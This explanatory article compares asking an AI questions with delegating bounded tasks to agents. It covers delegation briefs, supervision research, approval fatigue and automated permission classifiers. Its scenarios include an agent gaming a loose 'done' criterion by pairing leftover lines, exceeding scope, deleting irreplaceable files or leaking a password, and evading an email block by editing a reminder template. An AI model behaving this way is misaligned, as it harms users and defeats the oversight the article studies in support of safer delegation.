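# Assigning tasks to AI agents compared with asking AI questions: review and accountability

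## Asking an AI a question and assigning it a task

People use AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude in two main ways. In conversational question answering, a person asks a question, the AI replies in text, and the person decides what to do with the reply and does it. In bounded delegation, a person gives a goal with stated limits to an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as editing files or running commands. The agent does the work and returns it for the person to accept or reject.

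Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "agent". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, uses the term for any AI system with tools that let it take actions. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents, which act, from chatbots, which mostly answer. They add that a person who delegates work to an agent also gives it a good deal of discretion over how to do the job, because a short instruction in ordinary language leaves most of the method open.

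### Four questions about one job

A finance officer who must reconcile 1,200 expense lines with their receipts might ask a chatbot how to do it. The chatbot suggests a spreadsheet formula that pairs lines and receipts by date and amount. The officer pastes it in, finds that hotel bills in foreign currencies don't match, asks about those, and applies the next answer. The officer continues this way until the workbook seems right, though it may still contain errors.

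In the delegated version, the officer writes a brief that states the goal, the limits, the permissions and the criteria for accepting the result, then gives an agent access to the folder with the workbook and the receipts. The agent returns a corrected workbook and a list of exceptions, such as lines with no receipt. Anthropic launched one product for this kind of work, Cowork, in January 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) includes the example of Cowork making a spreadsheet of expenses from a pile of screenshots.

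The two versions differ on four questions: who chooses the steps, who carries them out, what comes back, and when the person can check.

With the chatbot, the officer formally chooses the steps. An officer who knows little about spreadsheets will probably take whatever formula the chatbot offers, but nothing happens until the officer picks it. With the agent, the officer makes some of the choices and the agent makes the rest. The best measurement of this split comes from software work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning decisions (the goal, the general approach and when the work is finished) and execution decisions (details such as which files to edit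 and which commands to run). People made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions. These figures are rough because they depend on a model's reading of transcripts.

For the expense job, planning would include deciding that a restaurant tip counts as part of the meal, and execution would include working out how to read a date off a blurred receipt. Anthropic's researchers used a similar case to explain what they meant by expertise. An accountant who has never written Python is still an expert at a scripting task if they state exactly which reconciliation rules the script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong at month-end. The accountant does the planning and leaves nearly all the execution to the agent.

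The officer with the chatbot carries out every step. In the other version, the agent does this in a workspace, which consists of the files, tools, accounts and network access it can use during the task. Each prompt in the Claude Code sessions led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four rounds of prompt and response, or roughly forty actions in total.

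The chatbot gives the officer advice, and the officer still has to do the job. The agent returns a work package, which consists of the changed workbook, the agent's report on what it did, and whatever evidence supports the result. The officer then has to judge the work.

The remaining difference is when the officer can check the work. In the chat, the officer can look at each answer before using it, and can try a formula on ten rows before copying it down the column. An officer who skips that trial can still spread a bad formula over all 1,200 lines in a second. The agent may have made hundreds of matching decisions before the officer looks at any of them. Sometimes nobody is available to look sooner. SiliconANGLE (2026) described how a Cowork user can schedule Monday's client preparation for 6 a.m., so that a briefing document and follow-up emails are ready when the user gets to the office.

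### Cases in between

Plenty of everyday uses fit neither description cleanly. The table below puts three of them between the two versions of the expense job.

| Case | Who chooses the steps | Who carries them out | What comes back | When the person can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer asks a chatbot | Officer | Officer | Advice in text | Before using each answer |
| Chatbot searches the web | Chatbot for the searches, person for the rest | Chatbot searches, person does the rest | Text with links | Before using each answer |
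| Research report after 20 minutes | Person sets the question, AI nearly everything else | AI researches, person acts on the findings | A finished document | At the end, before acting on it |
| Agent that the user corrects at every step | Mostly the person | Agent | Changed files, a piece at a time | At each step |
| Agent gets the expense folder | Officer sets the rules, agent the method | Agent | Workbook and list of exceptions | Mostly at the end |

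A chatbot that searches the web uses a tool and takes actions, so it could count as an agent under a definition based only on tool use. That label hardly matters to the finance officer, because if the chatbot looks up the tax authority's rule on meal receipts, the officer still reads the reply, follows the link if in doubt, and applies the rule by hand. The only new check is whether the chatbot chose a reliable page and read it correctly.

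The research report comes closer to being an assigned task. The system has chosen dozens of sources and discarded others, and the reader sees only the result. Yet it has changed nothing outside the chat, and a wrong report does no damage until somebody relies on it. The 20 minutes it took are a poor guide to whether it was a question or a task. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. Most stretches of agent work were therefore much shorter than this research report, even though the report only produces something to read.

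The reverse case is an agent that the user corrects at every step. The software does the work in real files, but the person still chooses the steps and can check each one. Claude Code's default settings at the time were close to this, because they required the user to approve every action, a control known as action approval. Many users moved away from it. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. A person using the same product can therefore move from one row of the table to the next over a few months.

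The difference between asking a question and assigning a task is better treated as one of degree on each of the four questions, with conversational question answering and bounded delegation as names for the two ends. A single boundary could be drawn where the software first changes something outside the conversation. That point matters because an error past it can take effect without any further act by a person, but using it as the boundary would classify some cases oddly. An agent that works on a copy of the workbook changes nothing that counts until the officer replaces the original with the copy. An officer who pastes in a chatbot's formula without reading it lets the chatbot's choice through, just as if an agent had typed it.

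In an Economic Index report (the company's series on how people use Claude) with data from spring 2026, Anthropic rated how much decision-making people left to the AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork, a small but real difference. About two thirds of it came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. In the clearest example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session for similar requests contained a single human prompt. Claude Code users tend to choose stronger models, which might explain part of the 0.37-point gap, but a difference of 0.26 points remained among sessions on the mid-range Sonnet models.

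This comparison groups Cowork, an agent, with ordinary chat, so it probably understates the gap between chat and agents.

### Supervisory control

Engineers studied the delegated end of this range long before language models. In what the engineer Thomas Sheridan called human supervisory control, a person directs and oversees a machine that does the acting, such as an aircraft autopilot or an industrial robot. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the framework in five stages. The supervisor first plans, by learning what the process and the machine can do and deciding on the goals and constraints. The supervisor then teaches, by turning the plan into instructions, and monitors the machine as it runs. If something goes wrong, the supervisor intervenes, either by revising the instructions, which returns to the teaching stage, or by taking more direct control.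 When the job ends satisfactorily, the supervisor learns from it and uses the lessons in the next plan.

The officer who delegates the expense folder follows much the same steps: deciding on the matching rules, writing the brief, watching at least the start of the run, stopping the agent if it begins to overwrite the wrong column, and writing a better brief next month. The framework mostly doesn't apply to the officer who asks the chatbot, because that officer does the work in the ledger and has no machine to monitor there.

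Sheridan's five stages fit AI agents imperfectly. Park and colleagues observe that Sheridan's machines largely executed goals or instructions that people had specified, whereas a coding agent works out much of the method itself. An autopilot can hold 10,000 metres without having to work out what "hold" means, but an agent told to reconcile expenses has to decide what counts as a match wherever the brief doesn't specify it, and the supervisor may discover that decision only from the result. For this reason, Park and colleagues, after observing 19 experienced developers, reworked the five stages into seven, with a separate stage for review.

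### How much people delegate

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how people divide their AI use between asking questions and assigning tasks. Its figures cover only Claude users, and most come from its own classifiers.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Anthropic is an extreme case of delegation because it builds agents and has arranged its work around them, so the ratio cannot be assumed to hold for offices in general.

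Customers still use Claude Code mainly for software, though less than they did. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions that Anthropic classed as fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share for writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. Cowork is a closer match for the finance officer. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions from May 2026, of which 33.4% fell under business process and operations, a category that includes reconciling spreadsheets. Content creation and copywriting made up 16.4%, and software development only 8.7%. Finance has no category of its own, so the data don't show how many of those sessions involved accounts. Anthropic also capped the number of sessions it sampled per hour, so the data show shares of use but not total volume or growth.

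People now use chat to produce written work as well as to ask questions. In the spring 2026 data, explanations were the most common output of chat and Cowork conversations, at 17%, while documents and reports made up 15% and guidance 11%. Overall, Anthropic found that conversational outputs, such as explanations, accounted for about a third, as did written deliverables, such as presentations.

The share of conversations in which users delegate a task to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August 2025. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) first published this widely repeated finding in September 2025, in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, and Anthropic (2026) gave the same figures in its January 2026 Economic Index report. Mittal and colleagues cite the January report but mistakenly attribute the figures to Claude Code.

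The increase was in the share of "directive" conversations, in which a user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. This is a broader category than bounded delegation. Anthropic's example is "translate this document", which needs no workspace and may return only text in the chat window. Translation is also among the outputs that scored lowest for autonomy in the spring 2026 data, because the source text largely determines the answer. A person can therefore assign a whole task in one message and leave the AI very little to decide.

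By November 2025 the directive share had fallen back to 32%. Anthropic concluded that the August figure had overstated the speed of the change, though it still saw an underlying trend towards automation. A change of classifier may also have contributed to the August peak. When Appel and colleagues reran the August data with the older classifying model, directive use still rose significantly, but automated use, the wider category that includes it, was 45% instead of 49%.

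Collaborative use, in which people learn, iterate or ask for feedback, rose slightly on Claude.ai, from 52% in November to 53% in February, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The February figure comes from conversations that Anthropic (2026) sampled from one week for its March 2026 report. Delegation to agents could still have grown over this period, because jobs that users move from the chat window to Claude Code drop out of the Claude.ai figures. According to Anthropic, the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

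## What the person hands over: goal, limits and permissions

In a conversation, the finance officer can settle details as they come up. An officer who gives an agent the expense folder has to settle most of them beforehand: what the job is, what the agent may touch, what it should return, and how to decide whether to accept the result. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) treats these as the four parts of a delegation contract, written as an ordered list, or tuple, of task, authority, work package and acceptance context (T, A, W, C). Schmalbach applies them to coding agents, but they fit the expense job just as well.

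| Part | What it contains | For the expense folder |
|---|---|---|
| T, task | Objective, scope, non-goals, success criteria | Match March's 1,200 lines with their receipts. Leave February alone, and don't judge whether an expense was justified. The job is done when every line has either one matching receipt or an entry in the exceptions list with a reason. |
| A, authority | Files the agent may change, commands it may run, forbidden actions | Read the receipts and edit a copy of the workbook, but only the columns for receipt number and category. Don't change any amount or date, delete or rename a receipt, email an employee, or approve a payment. |
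| W, work package | The result and the evidence for it | The edited copy, the exceptions list, and a report giving the matching rules, the exchange rates used and the lines that were hard to call. |
| C, acceptance context | Who reviews the work, and against what criteria | The officer confirms that the total still equals the card statement, opens 40 receipts at random and every exception above £200, then replaces the original workbook or sends the copy back. |

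A definition of "done" that allows exceptions gives the agent an honest way to finish. If the officer had instead written "every line has a receipt", an agent could have met the criterion by pairing leftover lines with leftover receipts.

A chat has the same four parts, but most of them are trivial. The task is the latest question, the work package is a piece of text, and the officer decides whether to use each reply as it arrives. The chatbot needs almost no authority because the officer makes every change.

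Few people write all this down when they delegate. Schmalbach points out that most delegation contracts are implicit, consisting of the prompt, the file permissions, the restrictions on the agent's software environment and the reviewer's habits. For the officer, that could mean a one-line request, whichever folder was open, and a habit of glancing at the total. In Schmalbach's experiment, writing the contract out made agents' work easier to review but no more correct, and the runs took 38% longer.

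The officer can also set limits through instructions in the brief or through technical controls. An instruction such as "don't change the amounts" works only if the agent follows it, whereas a locked column prevents the change as long as the agent can't unlock it. Technical limits can have gaps too. *Agentic Agile-V* (Koch, 2026), a proposal for organising engineering work with agents, cites a stress test showing that the permission checks in Claude Code's auto mode could fail in ambiguous cases, especially where the agent could get the same effect by editing a file as by running a command. An officer leaves a similar gap by blocking the agent from sending email but letting it edit the template for Friday's automatic reminders.

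### Why a brief always leaves discretion

However long the officer makes the brief, the agent will still have choices to make, such as what counts as a "match". A hotel bill for €212.40 appears on the card statement as £183.15, because the bank converted it two days later and added a fee. The officer could allow a difference of 2%, which would cover the hotel bill. But two taxi fares of £18.40 and £18.60 on the same day would then each match both receipts, so the brief needs a rule for ties. A rule based on the passenger's name fails for the many taxi receipts that don't have one.

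The officer also hasn't seen everything in the folder, which is partly why they are delegating. It may contain one restaurant bill that covers three lines, or a receipt in a language the officer can't read. Other gaps come from things the officer knows too well to mention, such as the sales team's habit of always putting its annual dinner on one person's card.

Adding a criterion can introduce a new ambiguity. One of Schmalbach's tasks was to clean up duplicated code, and the explicit contract required the logic to exist in exactly one place. AI reviewers rated the results as more ambiguous than those from an ordinary request, because the criterion drew attention to how much the shared code should do. Only three pairs of runs support this finding.

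A misunderstanding in a chat is usually easy to fix. If the officer asks for a formula that matches "by amount" and the chatbot uses the amount before tax, the first ten rows look wrong, the officer mentions it, and the next reply corrects the formula. Some misunderstandings don't show right away, though, and the officer may then use the bad formula in a lot of later work. An agent that makes the same mistake may match several hundred lines, build the exceptions list from what is left over, and write a report explaining the exceptions. The officer then has to find the mistake and work out which parts of the result depend on it.

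Koch proposes that a person and an AI first talk until the goal is clear, while misunderstandings are still easy to correct. They then turn what they have agreed into a short brief, which the person reviews before the agent starts. Koch argues that the long chat makes a poor set of instructions because it contains assumptions the person has since dropped, leaves limits unstated, and makes it hard for a reviewer to tell which instruction led to which change. Koch bases this on a reading of the research literature and has not tested the procedure against letting the agent work from the chat.

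Besides the task and the limits, Koch's minimum contents for a brief include the evidence the agent must return, the level of risk, and what Koch calls execution context, meaning the practical information needed to do the work. In software, this includes the commands that build and test the program. For the officer, it might be where the company keeps its official exchange rates, which the officer could easily forget to mention after knowing it for years.

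### Asking and proceeding

When an agent detects a gap in the brief, it can stop and ask, or it can make an assumption and carry on. An interruption has a fairly predictable cost, *I*. A wrong assumption costs the rework, *R*, but only if the assumption is in fact wrong, which has some probability *p*. On average, asking is cheaper when

*p* × *R* > *I*.

Suppose the brief doesn't specify whether a restaurant tip counts as part of the meal. Answering a question takes the officer 5 minutes, including the time to get back to other work. If the agent guesses wrong, redoing and rechecking the restaurant lines takes 60 minutes. The break-even probability of a wrong guess is therefore 5/60, or about 8%. At a 5% chance of guessing wrong, carrying on leads to 3 minutes of rework on average, which is less than the time needed to answer a question, so the agent should carry on. At 20%, the average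 is 12 minutes, and the agent should ask.

That calculation assumes that the officer will notice a wrong guess. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the officer misses it, and that correcting it after the month's accounts have closed takes 600 minutes. A wrong guess then takes an average of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 600 = 222 minutes to correct, and the break-even probability drops to about 2%. The agent should therefore ask about the tip even at a 5% chance of error. The gaps most worth asking about are often those where a reviewer is least likely to notice a wrong guess.

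Grouping questions also changes whether asking is worthwhile. In the simpler case, suppose there are four separate gaps, each with a 5% chance of a wrong guess that would take an hour to rework. They are not worth four interruptions. But if the officer can answer all four in a single 8-minute message, asking is worthwhile because it saves an expected 12 minutes of rework. Grouping favours asking near the start, when the agent has looked through the folder but has not yet built anything on its assumptions.

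The agent can also make a wrong guess quicker to undo. If it records tips in a separate column, with one setting to include them in the meal total or leave them out, the rework might fall from 60 minutes to 10. The break-even probability then rises to 50%, and the agent can reasonably carry on and list the assumption in its report. If a question can't wait until the end, the agent can often work on other lines in the meantime, which helps a great deal if it started at 6 a.m. and the officer arrives at 9.

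The main weakness of this arithmetic is that nobody knows *p*, so the agent has to estimate how likely it is to have misread the officer. The formula doesn't help with a misreading the agent hasn't detected, because the agent won't ask about it. The officer's answer could also be wrong. The formula works best for gaps that are easy to see, such as a missing exchange rate.

There is little evidence on how often agents should ask questions, and the answer must depend heavily on the task. All 64 runs in Schmalbach's experiment passed hidden checks without anyone answering a question. On those small, well-specified software tasks, questions would have slowed the work without preventing an error, but a task involving a folder of 1,200 real expenses leaves much more unspecified.

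### What developers require of their models

In September 2025, OpenAI added rules for this situation to its Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, as those models moved "beyond chat into more agentic use cases" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). The *Model Release Notes* compare the agent to a consultant working under a scope of work, who may act only as the client has agreed, explicitly or implicitly. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* acknowledged that the models in OpenAI's products did not yet fully follow it.

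Under that version, a model doing a multi-step job needed a scope, shared with the user, that set out which sub-goals it could pursue, which side effects were acceptable (time, money, access to data), and when it had to pause for clarification or approval. The product could supply the scope. For example, if a user had turned on automatic code changes and asked for a bug fix, the model could edit the file immediately. For a larger job, the model could propose the scope. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for flights, a hotel and transport for a business trip to London, and the model first sends one message listing its assumptions, such as non-stop flights, a $4,000 budget and 24 hours to finish booking. The user can correct any of them before the model spends anything.

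The model had to keep to the agreed scope even if stepping outside it seemed to be in the user's interest. If it couldn't finish within the scope, or a wider scope would give a much better result, it had to tell the user and get approval. Every scope also needed a time limit, after which the model would stop until the user confirmed a new one. Any agents it delegated work to had to observe the same limits. Under these rules, an expense agent that finds February's ledger full of mistakes should report them and leave the ledger unchanged.

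To limit side effects, OpenAI told models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse. If a user asks a model to clear out old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead of deleting them, and it should show the user which newsletters it plans to cancel. Archiving lowers *R* in the formula above.

The 2025 rules also warned against asking for confirmation too often. People who have to confirm every trivial action may get into the habit of confirming everything. An unnecessary question therefore takes five minutes of the officer's time and may also make the officer less attentive to the next question.

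In its Model Spec, OpenAI wanted models to be more cautious when they can act than when they are only chatting. If a chat request is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. When it can act, it should lean towards caution and keep the expected harm from anything irreversible low. For example, a model may advise a user on how to handle a difficult colleague, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative. The user can reject bad advice before acting on it, but would have no chance to stop a message the model sent unprompted.

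OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation, as with the taxi receipts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with a few changes that matter for delegated work.

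The rule on controlling side effects has moved from the "root" level, which neither users nor developers can override, to the "user" level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though according to Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, it made no practical difference given what users could already do. The requirement to treat side effects as real, even when a task looks like a test or a simulation, remains at root level. Under a new note, models must not get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, which would rule out the trick with the reminder template. A new section on supporting human oversight also requires models to accept correction and shutdown and to keep their actions easy to follow.

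The new version also has more on context. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a subsection on how earlier conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. If the officer ruled on tips in February, an agent with access to that exchange shouldn't need to ask again in March. However, the agent might wrongly apply the February ruling to something else, and Mowshowitz reports that the guidance warns against overgeneralising.

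Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the gap, if anything. In a delegated task, an officer can check fairly easily whether the agent broke a rule about staying in scope, but would find it much harder to check whether it showed good character. Good character might still guide the agent better in a case that no rule covers.

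An earlier decision is whether to delegate the task at all. Microsoft's *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool* recommends breaking a job into steps and judging each one by how repeatable it is, what happens if the output is wrong, how easily someone would spot an error, and how much speed matters. (Copilot is the company's AI assistant.) The expense job gets a mixed result. It recurs every month, and the officer can check its figures against the receipts, but Microsoft gives incorrect spreadsheet formulas as an example of an error that may go unnoticed. Microsoft also advises leaving final approvals and the definition of unclear goals to people. The officer would therefore write the matching rules and approve the payments, and the agent would do the matching.

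### The cost of writing the brief

An obvious objection is that the officer could have reconciled the expenses in the time it took to write down the tolerances, the rule for ties and the forbidden columns. This objection is stronger than it may look, because a thorough brief has to cover possible cases, most of which won't come up. Someone doing the job by hand has to make many of the same decisions, but only for the cases that do.

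People usually reply that the officer can reuse the brief. Suppose a monthly job takes 3 hours by hand, the first brief also takes 3 hours to write, and updating it takes 15 minutes each later month. The officer saves no time in the first month. Over a year, writing and updating the brief takes 345 minutes, or about 29 minutes a month, compared with 180 minutes a month for doing the job by hand. Checking the results would take additional time.

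Software developers already write instruction files that an agent reads at the start of every task. The studies that Koch reviews give mixed results. One found that in projects with a file in a common format, AGENTS.md, agents finished sooner and produced less output for the user to pay for. Another found that such files can make agents less successful and more expensive when they include unnecessary requirements. Packages of reusable procedures usually helped only a little unless they fitted the field and project. Koch concludes that standing instructions should be short and free of contradictions, and that people should remove outdated ones. An outdated tax rule in the officer's brief would cause the same error in the accounts every month.

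Reuse doesn't help with a job that comes up only once. For such a job, the officer can save time by writing less and letting the agent draft the rest. In the London example, the user wrote a few sentences and then only had to correct a list. The right amount of detail depends on the risk. Koch would accept a throwaway prototype after a quick trial, but would require traceable requirements, independent tests and explicit sign-off for anything that involves payments.

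## What happens during the run, and what the person can see or stop

Once the officer has handed over the brief and the expense folder, the agent works in a loop. It first lists the files, opens the workbook and looks at some receipts. It then makes a plan, such as extracting the date and amount from every receipt before matching any. Some products show this plan to the user for approval. To act, the model writes a command, which the software around it runs. The output goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next command. The agent sometimes checks its work, for example by comparing the workbook's total with the card statement, and keeps working if the figures differ. It stops when it has finished, needs to ask a question, reaches a technical limit, or is interrupted by the officer.

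In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped itself and why people interrupted it, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The agent most often stopped itself to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%), to ask for missing passwords or other access (12%), or to get approval before acting (11%). People interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be asking at the right moments.

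With a chatbot, the officer carries out every outside action, and so at least knows which file and which column a formula went into.

### Effects outside the result

Suppose the agent runs short of disk space while converting receipts and deletes a folder named "old scans" that holds the only copies of January's receipts. Or suppose it opens a text file containing the password to the company's bank portal and sends the contents to an online currency converter. In both cases the officer gets back a correct workbook and could check all 1,200 lines without discovering the loss or the leak.

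To catch effects like these, someone has to look at the agent's actions before or while they happen, or in a log afterwards. Logs seem to get little use. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

### Seven stages of supervision

To find out how people divide their attention over a whole task, Park and colleagues watched each of their 19 developers work with an agent for about 40 minutes, then asked them to diagram how they supervise. The researchers derived seven stages from the sessions and diagrams.

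| Stage | What the developer does | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and success criteria | Monitor or wait |
| Monitor | Watches the agent's reasoning, commands and early output | Wait, review, or back to plan |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Monitor or review |
| Review | Compares the finished work with what they wanted | Teach, manual fix, update assets, or a new plan |
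| Teach | Sends the agent a correction | Monitor or wait, then review |
| Manual fix | Makes the correction by hand | Review |
| Update assets (optional) | Records lessons in instruction files and other lasting material | The next plan |

The developer often revises the plan several times, alone or with an AI. The agent can act on a plan written in ordinary language, so the plan is also the first instruction. In Sheridan's older framework, teaching came straight after planning, but here teaching only covers corrections.

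Most corrections come after a review. If the officer finds that the agent has converted hotel bills at the wrong exchange rate, the officer sends a correction, the agent runs again, and the officer reviews the new result. If only one category is wrong, retyping the cell and checking it is quicker. A developer who notices a fundamental problem while monitoring stops the run and goes back to planning. The officer also adds the exchange-rate rule to the standing instructions, so next month's agent starts with it.

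None of Sheridan's five stages corresponds to waiting. While waiting, one participant planned and started another task, and a second sometimes watched YouTube. The officer can't interrupt an action they aren't watching, so during a wait they depend on limits and pause points set beforehand.

Some developers hand part of the monitoring to software. In Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues also analysed, one developer had built a relay between two agents, and the relay froze and sent an alert if anything odd happened. Another relied on hooks, small programs that run automatically every time an agent reaches a set point, because the agent may gradually stop following a written rule.

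The framework describes how developers supervise but doesn't establish which habits work best. Park and colleagues acknowledge that showing participants Sheridan's stages before the drawing exercise may have influenced the diagrams. They expect the framework to apply to other office work but haven't tested it there.

### Approving actions

Many agents ask the person to approve single actions during a run, a step that isn't one of the seven stages. Approval differs from review because the person has to predict the effect of a command that hasn't run yet, often in the middle of other work, while a reviewer has a finished result and can come back to it.

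In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked developers how carefully they reviewed their agents' code and approved their agents' actions. They found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated, and 67% among the rest. That gap could easily be due to chance, though the sample is too small to rule out a larger real difference. But careful code review doesn't guarantee careful approval, since three in five careful reviewers still often approved some type of action without close review.

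The developers were least careful about access to the internet, external services and connected tools, which 36% often approved without close review. They were most careful about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% still often approved this without close review. Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact changes to each file, less often approved several of the riskier types of request without close review, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

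The autonomy developers gave agents depended more on the developer than on the work. On a scale from close supervision to independent work, 53% of developers gave agents high autonomy in testing and 34% did in planning. But differences between activities explained only 2.1% of the variation in ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. Most of the variation was explained by neither. Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and the researchers found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards.

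Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful about approvals either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. That adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. Only 46 people reported no incidents or worrying practices, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

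Developers usually stepped in during a run over the direction of the work, because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% had intervened over a risky or destructive command. The check-ins they wanted partly reflected this experience. More than half (57%) wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and this was more common among people who had corrected misunderstandings (66%) than among others (40%). But the most popular check-in, at 65%, was before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code.

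Although 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, 63% also found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor an agent while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to admit approving code they didn't fully understand. The demands of monitoring may lead developers to approve such code, but the survey can't establish that.

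All these figures are self-reported, so people may have misremembered how often they looked closely or described themselves as more careful than they are. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit, not a mistake. They didn't ask whether developers had approved some commands in advance. They kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless, duplicate and possibly fraudulent ones, and they don't claim that the sample represents developers in general.

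### Careless or watchful

Records of actual use avoid the problem of self-reporting, but they can be interpreted in more than one way. Experienced Claude Code users turn on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. In its February study, Anthropic found that users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%.

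One reading is that people grow careless. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) gives some support to this from reviews of finished work. As 400 repeat reviewers of agents' code gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments.

Anthropic prefers another interpretation, that users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems. New users who approve every action have little need to interrupt because they can refuse at each prompt, while experienced users who let the agent run have to interrupt to change anything. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, which partly fits this interpretation.

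The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* was sceptical because experienced users didn't intervene much more often. Anthropic itself notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. An interruption also doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught an error, since 7% of interruptions came from people who had received enough help to go on alone.

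Both readings are probably right, but about different risks. People who watch a run can often tell when the agent has misunderstood the job, because the signs build up over many steps. They are much less likely to catch a single dangerous command. A user who has switched from approving to watching may supervise the direction of the work quite well and still miss a command that deletes January's receipts.

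Anthropic also warns that the pattern may not hold outside software. People can test and compare results fairly easily in software, but in finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

### Approval fatigue

Having to approve every step would protect the officer from a dangerous command if the officer read each request properly. Suppose the agent asks 100 times a day, one request in 2,000 is harmful, and each takes 20 seconds to read. The officer would spend about 11 hours over 20 working days to catch one harmful command. Long before then, most people would start clicking "approve" without reading, and nearly every click would be right. This loss of attention through repetition is called approval fatigue.

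Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users approve out of fatigue. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans arrive less often and are easier to compare with what the user wanted, which may explain much of the difference. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks altogether.

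Anthropic tested the effect with 1,053 paid testers in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The low early rate suggests that many people weren't reading the prompts closely even at the start.

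The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers with a live database at stake might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these prompts with an automated check. In auto mode, a separate classifier examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a comparable feature that passes final approval to a separate reviewer agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

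The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different work.

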